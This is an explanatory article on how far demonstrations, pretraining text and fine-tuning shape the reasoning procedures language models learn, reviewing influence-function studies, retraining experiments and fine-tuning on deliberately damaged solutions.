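# Whether training demonstrations determine the reasoning procedures that language models learn

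## What a demonstration is, and what it could determine

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To produce text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. On mathematics, logic and programming problems, models tend to do much better when they write out intermediate steps before the answer. These written steps are called the *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought.

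Models learn to write traces partly from *demonstrations*, which are worked solutions, written by people or other models, that a model is trained to reproduce token by token. A demonstration of long addition shows someone adding the units, carrying a one and then adding the tens. After training on many of these, a model will write similar lines. It may add in the way the lines describe, or it may get the digits by another method and write the lines because such lines usually come before an answer. A model's *reasoning procedure* is the method it actually uses to get from problem to answer, whether or not the trace describes that method.

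Researchers disagree about how far demonstrations determine the procedure a model learns. The answer matters to developers who want a model to reason differently, because they need to know whether rewriting its training solutions would be enough. It also matters to people who check a model's work by reading its reasoning trace, because they assume some link between the text and the model's computation.

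### Where demonstrations enter training

The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. That text includes textbook solutions, forum answers and commented code, though nobody has labeled them as demonstrations. The result is called a base model. Some developers end pretraining with a smaller, curated mix that contains reasoning traces by other models, a step known as mid-training, so their base models have been trained on a great many worked solutions before any later stage begins. Olmo 3, a family of models with public training data, was trained this way. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found that the word "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic traces in its mid-training mix.

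The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen demonstrations. It is usually called distillation when a stronger model wrote them. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a "Think" version that writes a long trace before each answer, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) gives the amounts of training data for the version with 7 billion parameters. That model's fine-tuning set held about 2.3 million traces from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The model was then trained on about 200,000 pairs of better and worse responses, and finally with reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts.

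In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model writes its own attempts, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training raises the probability of the attempts that got it right. Nobody supplies the steps. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long technical overview, expresses the goal as maximising

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(y, z | x),

the probability of the correct answer y to problem x, summed over every trace z that could lead to it. A trace with an invalid step counts towards that sum if it ends in the right place. Some developers skip fine-tuning and apply this stage directly to the base model, a route that the work on DeepSeek-R1 made well known in 2025.

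Even on that route, the model starts from whatever pretraining gave it. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, show this for the common setup that rewards good responses and penalises drift from the base model. If p₀ is the base model's distribution over responses y to a prompt x, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best attainable distribution is proportional to p₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β). Suppose a base model uses method A a thousand times as often as method B, and only B earns the reward of 1. B overtakes A once 1/β exceeds the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9. The Olmo 3 recipe leaves out the penalty, so the formula does not describe that run exactly, but training still has nothing to reward if the model never writes a successful attempt.

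### What the fine-tuning loss rewards

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to make a single number small. For a problem x and a demonstration consisting of tokens y₁ to y_T, that number is

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The loss is a sum over the tokens in the demonstration. Each token adds the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it based on the tokens before it, so a token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Pretraining uses the same sum over ordinary text.

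The loss rewards only high probability on the demonstrator's exact next token, given the demonstrator's earlier tokens. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats the target as a trace followed by an answer, and the standard loss gives every token in both the same weight. If the trace has 400 tokens and the answer has 2, the answer supplies 2 of the 402 terms. The loss gives no credit to a different solution that is equally correct. *RASFT* (2026) treats this as a weakness and proposes a modified method to fix it, since an expert's solution is only one possible path to the answer.

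The formula contains no term for how the network arrives at its probabilities. Two networks that assign the same probabilities to the same tokens have the same loss, even if one calculates and the other looks things up in a memorised table. Yu and colleagues nonetheless write that fitting long traces "compels the model to internalize intrinsic causal structures". Networks may tend to do this, but it is a hypothesis about learning that the formula does not imply. Later in the same survey, they set out findings for and against the hypothesis. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) claims more modestly that fine-tuning can teach answer format, a step-by-step style and the conventions of a task. It also warns of superficial imitation or memorisation where the human solutions are terse or unlike the model's own writing.

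What a model can learn by imitation depends on what the solutions it is trained on contain, so the word "imitation" does not imply a fixed limit. Li and Liu point out that the same loss can be used to train a model on solutions from people, from a stronger model, or from a search that kept only the attempts that passed a check.

### Three senses of "determine"

Demonstrations might determine the form of the trace, including its vocabulary, layout, order of steps, and habits such as double-checking. They might determine the answers a model gives to problems it has not seen, or the computation inside the network that produces both the trace and the answers.

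Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for another. Researchers can settle questions of form by reading traces. To assess answers, they have to test the model on new problems, and the choice of problems matters because a model can succeed in distribution (on problems like those in training) and fail out of distribution, for instance when a problem needs more steps than any demonstration had. To study computation, they have to look at the network's internal activity or interfere with it.

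*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), an agenda of open problems, draws a similar distinction when it defines capabilities. Under a behavioural definition, a model f has capability g over a domain A if f approximately equals g on every input in A, written f|_A ≈ g. A claim that a model can add must therefore specify which numbers. Another definition identifies a capability with a circuit, a part of the network that performs the function, whether or not the circuit is active on a given input. The agenda warns that results can look contradictory merely because researchers used different definitions. Claims that demonstrations do or do not "teach reasoning" can look contradictory for the same reason.

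### A sum that fits two procedures

Suppose a training set contains only sums in which no column reaches ten, such as 12 + 34 = 46. Ordinary addition with carrying fits every example, and so does a procedure that adds each column and drops any carry. The two procedures differ on 27 + 15, where carrying gives 42 and dropping the carry gives 32.

The ambiguous training set can be large. Of the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, 1,980 can be added without carrying. A model could train on all 1,980 pairs without an example that distinguishes the two procedures.

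Putting 27 + 15 = 42 into the training set rules out the procedure that drops every carry, but other incorrect procedures still fit. One carries from the units into the tens but discards anything beyond the tens, so it fails only on sums of 100 or more, such as 65 + 71, where it returns 36 instead of 136. Another has memorised the answer to 27 + 15 and drops the carry in every other sum. More examples rule out some of these alternatives but not all of them, and which procedure a network learns depends partly on what networks of that type learn most easily. *Foundational Challenges* reports an informal conjecture by Zhou and colleagues that transformers, the network design behind most language models, learn the shortest program that fits the training data, where programs are written in RASP-L, a small language that mirrors what transformers can compute. If the conjecture holds, training on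 carry-free sums should presumably push a model towards dropping the carry, since that procedure needs fewer instructions.

Fewer procedures are consistent with a demonstration that writes out the steps than with one that gives only the answer. A demonstration for 27 + 15 might read "7 plus 5 is 12, write 2, carry 1; 2 plus 1 plus 1 is 4; the answer is 42." A model that produces correct lines like these on new sums is handling carries, at least in its written steps. Even a demonstration of a carry-free sum can distinguish a procedure that checks for carries from one that doesn't, if the demonstrator writes "no carry" after each column. But if every training sum is carry-free, those words follow every column, and the model can learn to write them without checking whether the column's total reaches ten.

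The trace still doesn't show how the network computes each digit. To produce 12 after "7 plus 5 is", it may look up the sum in a stored table of the hundred single-digit sums, count up from seven, or combine a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit, as some addition circuits found in models do. It may even have worked out 42 before writing anything, then filled in the lines to match. No test of answers can distinguish a complete table from counting, because only a hundred single-digit sums exist and both methods get all of them right. In that case, even perfect demonstrations and test results would not determine which procedure the network uses.

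The trace can also affect the model's computation, because each token the model writes becomes input for later tokens. A model can read a carry from the trace, for example, instead of holding it internally. According to theoretical results in the same agenda, transformers cannot solve some fairly simple problems in a single pass, such as whether a path joins two points in a graph. If they can write a number of steps proportional to the length of the input, they can simulate finite automata, which are simple machines that move between states as they read. Demonstrations that get a model to write its steps can therefore let it run procedures that it otherwise could not, though the model may not use the written steps as the demonstrator did.

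### What researchers think models take from demonstrations

Sergey Levine, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in a June 2025 essay, *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, that language models copy human thinking from text. In this account, people learned how the world works and left a written record of their thinking, and a model that predicts the record acquires a "crude copy of human cognitive processes" without learning as people do. Levine offers this as an alternative to an inference many people find attractive, that a simple learning algorithm that produces abilities like those of the mind probably resembles the algorithm by which the mind acquired them. As evidence, Levine cites models that predict video, which are exposed to the physical world more directly but had not by then produced results comparable to those of next-token prediction on text. On this view, human writing influences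 a model's computation as well as the form of its output, and worked solutions should be an especially rich part of the record.

Shao and Cheng (2025), in *CoT is Not True Reasoning*, also speak of imitation but think models learn much less through it. In their account, an instruction to think step by step tightly constrains the output. It leads the model to produce text that resembles the multi-step explanations in its training data. Each step then conditions the next, and the answer is often right because text of that form usually led to right answers. They reserve "true reasoning" for a system that manipulates abstract symbols, combines known rules in new ways, understands cause and effect, follows logical principles and copes with problems of an unfamiliar structure. They write that a model may add three-digit numbers correctly by imitating carry steps, but would likely fail at arithmetic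 in a radically different symbolic system because it cannot derive the rules for itself. Shao and Cheng argue from theory and report no experiments, but others can test this prediction.

Another view is that the task largely determines which procedures a learner acquires. Any learner that has to get every sum right must handle carries somehow, whether it studied human solutions or was only rewarded for correct totals, so capable learners should develop similar methods. Levine's essay opens with an inference of this kind. A team at MIT has proposed a related idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis. According to Quanta Magazine, the team holds that very different models, exposed only to streams of data, are starting to converge on a shared representation of the world behind the data. Extending this claim from representations to reasoning procedures requires further argument, and human-like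 behaviour is not enough to justify it. Jake Russin, a postdoctoral researcher at Brown University, told The Brown Daily Herald, for *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find*, that training on human language implicitly pushes models to mimic human thinking. This makes it hard to know whether a resemblance comes from shared principles or from imitation.

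The remaining view is that demonstrations mostly bring out abilities the base model already has. According to *Beyond Templates* (2025), work with very small sets of demonstrations assumes that a few careful examples serve as templates that activate latent skills and need not add new knowledge. Yu and colleagues report that fewer than a thousand examples have often been enough. Li and Liu define *elicitation* as making a behaviour more reliable when the model could already produce it within a realistic number of attempts, and *creation* as making a behaviour achievable within that number when it previously was not. They insist that the choice between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning does not by itself determine which has happened.

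Wang and colleagues elicited higher accuracy from the Olmo 3 base model by fixing the first two tokens of its response, a full stop with line breaks and then "Okay", without changing its parameters. Its score on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with reinforcement learning. They then replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a mid-training mix and retrained from an earlier checkpoint. With "Chicken" as the opening word, the retrained model scored 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited mix. The opening word's effect thus came from the kind of text it had introduced in training. Because the edit changed the word but kept the solutions, the experiment gives little evidence about where the model's skill at solving the problems came from.

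Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, as the elicitation view holds, but that distillation, which trains on demonstrations, installs new ones. They compared nine base models with versions trained to write long traces. For each pair, they sorted the sentences of the traces into a small number of types and found, for each type, a direction in the base model's internal activity that induces it. They then let the base model write, shifting its activity along one of these directions at some of the points where the trained model would have chosen a different token. This closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between base and trained model for the four models trained only by reinforcement learning, but about 11% for the five whose training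 included demonstrations. They concede that the lower figure could reflect a failure of their method to find the right directions.

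## Tracing a model's reasoning back to its pretraining text

If later training only brings out problem-solving abilities that base models already have, the models must have learned those abilities from their pretraining text. That text is far too long to search by reading, so researchers estimate which documents influenced a given output, or they change the text and train a new model on it.

### Estimating the influence of one document

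The direct way to measure a document's effect is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the results. Doing this for millions of documents would take far too much computation. An *influence function* estimates the effect from an already trained model. It gives the rate at which some measure of the model's output would change if training put slightly more weight on one document.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, derive the formula from a simple condition. Let θ be the trained parameters, L(z, θ) the loss on document z, and f(θ) the log-probability of the answer under study. If training has reached a minimum of the average loss, the gradient there is zero. A small extra weight ε on z moves the minimum, and the gradient must be zero at the new one too. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε gives

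dθ/dε = − H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ),

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The chain rule then gives the influence of z on the answer:

I(z) = − ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

Suppose a model has one parameter and the average loss has curvature 4. As the parameter grows, the loss on z falls at a rate of 2 and the log-probability of the answer rises at a rate of 3. The parameter shifts by 2/4 = 0.5 per unit of extra weight on z, so the influence is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If the curvature were higher, the same shift would raise the loss on the rest of the data more, so the parameter would move less and the influence would be smaller.

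This derivation fits language models badly because their training usually stops short of a minimum and H may have no stable inverse. H is also too large to compute, with a row and a column for every parameter. A common approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and replaces its part of H with a product of two much smaller matrices. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used EK-FAC to extend influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings tested, partly because a change in a model's parameters need not correspond to a change in its behaviour.

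### Documents behind sums and documents behind facts

The best-known application to reasoning is *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024), which ranked 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on answers from two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 reasoning questions. For the reasoning questions, the smaller model did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved linear equations. Both also calculated the slope of a line through two points.

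Each question produced a list of 5 million scores, and the team correlated these lists. The lists were mostly positively correlated when questions needed the same procedure with different numbers, and the correlation was strongest for slope questions in the larger model. Most pairs of factual questions showed no correlation, and neither did most pairs of reasoning questions from different tasks. Similar wording could have produced this pattern, so the team repeated the experiment with control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning. The control questions mostly showed no correlation, although the team thinks the formatting of the steps explains some of the original correlation.

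The 500 most influential documents contained the answers to 55% of factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. They contained the answer to a reasoning question only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. The answers to individual reasoning steps were often available, however. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the team found some of these answers in documents ranked below the top 500.

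The documents that did rank highly often worked through similar problems. Code or a formula for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger. One document contained a JavaScript function that computed (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1) to find the equation of a line. Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, supplied about ten times as many top documents as its share of the data would predict, and other code sources supplied about twice as many. But code was also over-represented among the documents with the most negative scores, which made the models' answers less probable.

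Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models draw on procedural knowledge from many documents instead of retrieving answers. They examined only a sample of the pretraining data, so rarer documents outside the sample might have more influence, though the researchers consider this unlikely. They also ignored the effect of fine-tuning data, even though fine-tuned versions of the models wrote the answers.

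### What a high score can mean

A written solution to a slope problem contains the general formula, the formula with numbers substituted, and the results of two subtractions and a division. The solution's log-probability is a sum over all these tokens, so the JavaScript function could get a high score by making the formula more probable, even if it contributed nothing to the model's ability to subtract. A single score for the whole solution does not separate the effect on the formula from the effect on the arithmetic, so it cannot show that the model copied the procedure in the document.

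High-scoring documents may also share something else with the output. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues point out in *Under the Influence* (2026) that earlier work on pretraining data, including the Cohere study, did not explicitly verify that influential documents had the relevant property. They trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a given grammatical pattern or fact. Using the test cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right, they checked whether influence scores picked those sentences out. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the target pattern. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, although a keyword search found them perfectly. For facts from Wikipedia, 19% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact and 66% mentioned only one.

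Most of the other high-ranking grammatical examples were still related to the target. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". Sindlinger and colleagues did not test reasoning, but their results suggest treating the slope documents as relevant evidence whose exact contribution is unknown.

Pretraining text can influence how a model learns a procedure without describing that procedure. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) traced the origins of induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. In models with 14 to 160 million parameters, the most influential text was highly repetitive, such as LaTeX, XML, database entries and even meaningless strings of repeated letters. Removing the highest-scoring samples, at most 10% of the data, delayed the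 heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Random changes of the same size had little effect. An XML file does not describe how to look back and copy, but it is easier to predict for a network that can do so. The heads eventually reached similar strength whichever samples were removed or repeated, so no small set of documents was indispensable.

### Deleting one kind of worked solution

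Retraining gives firmer evidence than a score, and small models make it practical. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on equal parts web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic consisted of worked examples, single facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, descriptions in words, and code with the intermediate values in comments. Some training problems required multiplying and then adding, but none required adding and then multiplying. The main model, which had 152 million parameters, still learned to combine the operations in that order. It solved all 200 test problems that required it, while models trained without arithmetic solved none.

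The team then went back to a point in training at which the model solved 17 of the 200 problems and continued from there, leaving out a different kind of arithmetic text each time. Without the worked examples, the model ended up solving none of the problems, compared with 148 when the team removed the same amount of data at random. It solved 126 without the single facts, 139 without the code and about 144 without the verbal descriptions. The code and descriptions could not replace the worked examples, even though they showed the same kinds of calculation. The test used the worked examples' format, so the model may have needed them to learn how to lay out a solution as much as how to calculate one.

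Code helped more as preparation for arithmetic training than as part of it. In a separate experiment with 86-million-parameter models, one pretrained on code solved 130 of the 200 problems after a short phase of arithmetic training, while one pretrained on web text solved 26. Deleting code traces from the arithmetic phase did no more harm than deleting random data. This gives some support to the Cohere study's finding about code, but suggests that code helped the model learn the procedure faster rather than supplying it.

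In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) found a related effect in fine-tuning data, where code examples had a positive influence on mathematics and mathematics examples on code. They used the influence scores to change the mix to harder mathematics and easier code. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 20%, a gain of only three problems out of 30.

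Lee and colleagues also tested a method that estimates influence by differentiating through the actual training updates. Its scores predicted the results of retraining well over windows of 100 steps, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 in the larger model, but over a full run of the smaller model the correlation was about 0.2 or lower. Even accurate rankings of individual blocks of text did not carry over to a second run with a different random seed, batch size or optimiser, where the correlation was at most 0.09. The kinds of text that mattered were much more stable between runs. It is therefore safer to say that models learn slopes from text containing code and formulas than from any particular page.

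### Changing what a model reads first

In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a model on demonstrations of formal logic before any other text. They collected 247 rule patterns: 49 from propositional logic, 77 from the logic of syllogisms and 121 from first-order logic, which adds variables and quantifiers. A program built each derivation by working backwards from a conclusion through the rules. The model learned to predict each step from the premises, the earlier steps and the goal. Randomly renaming the symbols made it harder to succeed by memorising particular strings.

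After about 2.5 billion tokens of this, the team discarded the parts of the network tied to the logical vocabulary, kept the rest and trained it on about 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. They compared it with three other models of the same 254-million-parameter design. One trained first on procedures such as sorting, one trained first on artificial languages of nested brackets, and one trained only on ordinary text. On 17 elementary language tasks, including word formation and reading comprehension, the logic-first model averaged 87.4%, the bracket model 80.3%, the text-only model 77.3% and the sorting model 76.8%. The logic-first model also needed 36 billion fewer tokens of ordinary text than the text-only model to reach 80%.

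Cheng and colleagues had discarded the logical symbols, so the benefit must have come through the network's internal parameters and not through remembered wording. This is good evidence that early demonstrations can affect computation well beyond their own subject, but weaker evidence about reasoning, since the tasks were not reasoning benchmarks. The team also kept only tasks on which at least one of the models with symbolic training reached 80%, which may have favoured those models over the text-only one. No comparison model was trained on derivations from incorrect rules, so the gain might come from long, structured dependencies between symbols, whether or not the logic is valid.

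Early data can also limit what a model learns later. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) generated word problems that could place the same arithmetic in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, but only two-operation problems in another. They varied how common the second setting was, then applied reinforcement learning to longer problems in both.

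When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models failed to transfer their skill to it. At 1% they succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations. A solution counted only if every step and the final answer were correct. Pretraining therefore had to include the basic elements of the second setting, but not long solutions in it. On problems of up to ten operations, the models' solutions were mostly structured like those they had seen in the first setting. On longer problems, more of their solutions had different structures, especially after more exposure to the second setting.

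### Valid conclusions from plausible text

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, question whether a base model's answers are any evidence about reasoning. Pretraining trains a model to produce probable text, and good textbooks contain wrong answers followed by explanations of the mistake. A base model that gives a wrong answer may be continuing such a text, and any valid answer it gives is only incidentally valid.

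Chan and colleagues' main example begins "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,". Two simple mechanisms can complete it correctly. The first selects Sam, the name that has appeared only once, and the second, an induction head, copies the words that followed "Sam" earlier. If the second sentence is "Sam made dinner" instead, the same mechanisms produce "Ann had lunch", which does not follow. Chan and colleagues gave 13 base models 7,600 prompts of each form, and most of the models usually produced the predicted completion for both.

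The work on induction heads strengthens this objection. If the heads in larger models have similar origins, a valid conclusion about Sam's dinner may depend more on training on repetitive XML than on any text about conditionals. The objection is weaker for the arithmetic results, because the answer to (7 − 4) × 7 is 21, which does not appear in the question, so the model cannot produce it by copying from the prompt. Ruis and colleagues also used answers from models fine-tuned to follow instructions, on tasks where accuracy was at least 80%.

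A model trained on plausible text can still learn a valid procedure. Where correct sums are common, calculating the sum is a good way to predict the next token. The second version of the Ann and Sam prompt distinguishes valid reasoning from following the familiar pattern, much as 27 + 15 distinguishes carrying from dropping the carry. Comparing the most influential documents for the two versions would be a natural next test, but the Cohere study's reasoning questions were all mathematical and included no such pairs.

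## Fine-tuning on damaged demonstrations

The retraining experiments with small models removed whole kinds of worked solution. Fine-tuning lets researchers make more precise changes and study much larger models, because a few thousand demonstrations can change how a pretrained model solves problems. They can keep the starting model and the problems fixed, damage one property of every solution, and test the resulting models on new problems.

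### Random digits and shuffled steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, damaged demonstrations in six ways and fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. Before fine-tuning, the model already solved 85% of MATH-500 with traces of several hundred tokens. The original demonstrations were 4,618 correct solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, whose much longer traces include backtracking, changes of approach and checks of earlier results. The researchers tested each fine-tuned copy on MATH-500 and three other sets of competition problems: AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench.

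Some of the damage did not change the order of the steps. The team trained one copy of the model on an equal number of solutions that ended in a wrong answer. For other copies, they either replaced some of the digits with random ones, which could produce lines such as "1+1=3", or removed sentences containing phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively".

To damage the order, the researchers had a language model split each trace into steps wherever the reasoning backtracked, checked itself or changed direction. They then deleted steps, shuffled them, or replaced them with steps from correct solutions to other problems. They left the final write-up after each trace intact.

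| Demonstrations | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.7 as printed; 54.2 recalculated |
| Correct solutions | 66.3 |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 2.7 |
| All reasoning keywords removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 44.5 |

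The starting model's four scores average 54.2, a figure that also appears elsewhere in the paper, so 56.7 is probably a mistake. With the corrected average, the model trained on shuffled steps scores slightly above the starting model instead of slightly below it.

The fine-tuned models reproduced the defects in their demonstrations. Over 92% of responses from the model trained on shuffled steps opened with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. These responses averaged about 18,000 tokens on AIME problems, compared with 13,000 for the model trained on correct solutions. Models trained on inserted steps would write "Case 2" without a "Case 1". The demonstrations therefore closely determined the form of the traces. The scores measure their effect on the answers to new problems, and the experiment did not examine the computation that produced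 the traces or the answers.

### Structure against content

Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of a long reasoning trace matters much more than the content of its steps. By structure they mean how the steps connect logically, including where the solver reflects, backtracks or checks a result. A model can apparently learn to reason from demonstrations full of errors, as long as the steps come in a sensible order.

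Small differences in the table are weak evidence. Each of the 30 AIME problems is worth 3.3 points on that test. Training on wrong answers lowered the average score by 3.2 points, and three AIME problems accounted for 2.5 of those points. Removing 20% of the keywords gave a lower average (62.3%) than removing half of them (65.9%), which is hard to explain except as chance variation.

The larger differences are more reliable because they also appear on MATH-500. The model solved 3 fewer of the 500 problems when trained on solutions with wrong answers than when trained on correct solutions, 18 fewer when 70% of the digits were random, 37 fewer when steps were shuffled and 61 fewer when steps were inserted. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, also found that wrong answers did little harm. They trained the base version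 of the same model on 50 QwQ solutions and tested it 64 times on 256 competition problems. It averaged 19.3% after training on correct solutions, 21.2% on incorrect ones and 18.7% on solutions without the keywords.

The comparison between structure and content still depends on how much of each the researchers damaged, and there is no common scale for equating random digits with misplaced steps. The model averaged 62.3% with a third of the steps shuffled or deleted and 63.7% with a third replaced, about the same as with wrong answers or 70% random digits. Randomizing every digit, which is a change to content, lowered the score most.

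The fine-tuning loss helps to explain why fine-tuning still worked with 70% random digits but not with 100%. A random digit matches the original one time in ten. With 70% of digits replaced, the original appears with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and each of the other nine appears with probability 0.07. A model that can work out the original digit minimises its loss by giving it a probability of 0.37, which makes it by far the most probable digit. With every digit replaced, all ten have a probability of 0.1 whatever the problem, and a model minimises its loss by ignoring the arithmetic. This calculation is simplified, since errors in earlier lines make the original digit harder to work out.

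It also shows why random digits are a poor test of whether a model would learn incorrect arithmetic. Random errors do not favour any particular wrong answer. If every demonstration contained 1 + 1 = 3, the digit 3 would be the most probable continuation, and predicting it would reduce the loss. A false rule applied consistently could therefore have a very different effect from the same number of random errors, but Li, Cao and colleagues did not test one.

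Shuffling changes more than structure. Suppose one step derives x = 4 and the next substitutes 4 into an equation. If shuffling puts the second step first, its words are unchanged, but nothing yet justifies the 4. A model trained on many such traces learns to state results before deriving them. Replacing digits with random ones also breaks logical connections, because "1+1=3" does not follow from anything. Because the two kinds of damage overlap, the experiment can't cleanly attribute the loss of accuracy to one or the other.

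### How wrong the wrong solutions were

A solution with a wrong final answer may contain mostly correct steps. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) read ten wrong-answer solutions by Gemma-2-27B-IT and found only minor problems in six. Four of ten correct-answer solutions by the same model were fundamentally flawed.

One example asks how many programmes of four courses a student can choose from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin, if English and at least one mathematics course are compulsory. The model correctly counted three programmes containing both mathematics courses. For programmes with only one of them, it said that the student must choose one more course from History, Art and Latin, which gives three ways. The student actually has to choose two, but there are also three ways to do that for each mathematics course, so the total of nine was correct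 even though the reasoning was invalid. Selecting training solutions by their final answer would keep this one and exclude a solution with valid reasoning but an error in the last addition.

Chandra and colleagues then made the content much worse. They had the 27-billion-parameter model write completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with its correct-answer solutions to train Gemma-2-2B. The small model's best score on MATH-500 fell steadily as the flawed share rose:

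| Share of flawed solutions | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 23 |
| 25% | 18 |
| 50% | 14 |
| 75% | 12 |
| 100% | 8 |

The small model scored 12% without fine-tuning, so training it on demonstrations with thoroughly bad content lowered its score. Its initial loss was almost the same on all five mixtures, which suggests that an unfamiliar style did not cause the drop.

The content of solutions also mattered on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Gemma-2-2B scored zero without examples or fine-tuning, 36% after training on correct solutions, and 16% after training on wrong solutions that still obeyed the puzzle's rules. Correct steps were presumably more useful there because the model started with less skill.

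Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, by contrast, had already learned much mathematics before Li, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned it. In a separate test, the team sampled up to 128 attempts at each OlympiadBench problem from several models before fine-tuning, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. Fine-tuning on long traces improved single-attempt accuracy about as much as allowing the original models 2 to 16 attempts. Models that gained little from extra attempts, such as Llama-3.1-8B, also gained little from the demonstrations. This fits the account that fine-tuning elicits abilities a model already has.

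It also suggests a narrower reading of the table. The starting model could already do the arithmetic, so it had little to learn from correct digits. It did not already write long traces that checked their own results, so damaging that pattern removed most of what the demonstrations could teach it. Content might matter much more for a model that still had to learn the arithmetic.

The most extreme deletion test is also harder to interpret because removing every step leaves only a short write-up. The model trained on these write-ups averaged about 600 tokens per response on AIME problems. When the team trained the same starting model on short solutions from a public dataset, its MATH-500 score fell from 84.8% to 70.4%, so some of the harm from deletion may come from teaching the model to write less. Replacing steps with others of the same kind avoids this problem, and it reduced accuracy even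 more than deletion did.

### Which parts of a trace a model can do without

Whether deleting part of a trace does harm depends on which part is deleted. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) removed the middle of each trace and kept the beginning and end. They treated each paragraph as a step, kept 200 steps per trace and fine-tuned on 1,000 solutions. The scores below are averages over AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

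| Part of each trace used | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (%) | Qwen3-8B-Base (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete trace | 73.5 | 63.9 |
| Beginning and end | 75.2 | 64.5 |
| Beginning only | 73.7 | 61.0 |
| End only | 71.8 | 57.0 |
| Steps selected at random | 70.9 | 58.2 |

Most of the larger model's gain from dropping the middle came from AIME 2024, so it is safer to conclude that the middle was dispensable than that it was harmful. Random selection kept the same number of steps and did worse. Dropping the middle leaves nearly every remaining step next to a step it follows from, whereas random selection breaks many of these connections. This supports part of the case for structure, but it also shows that a model can learn from a trace that is missing a large part of its argument.

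Hwang and colleagues think models fill in the missing steps from their own knowledge. In one test, they replaced part of a trace with text written by a model that had not been fine-tuned, then measured how predictable the original answer was. Replacing the middle made the answer very slightly more predictable, and replacing either end made it less so. The differences were small, and predicting an answer at the end of a supplied trace is easier than finding it.

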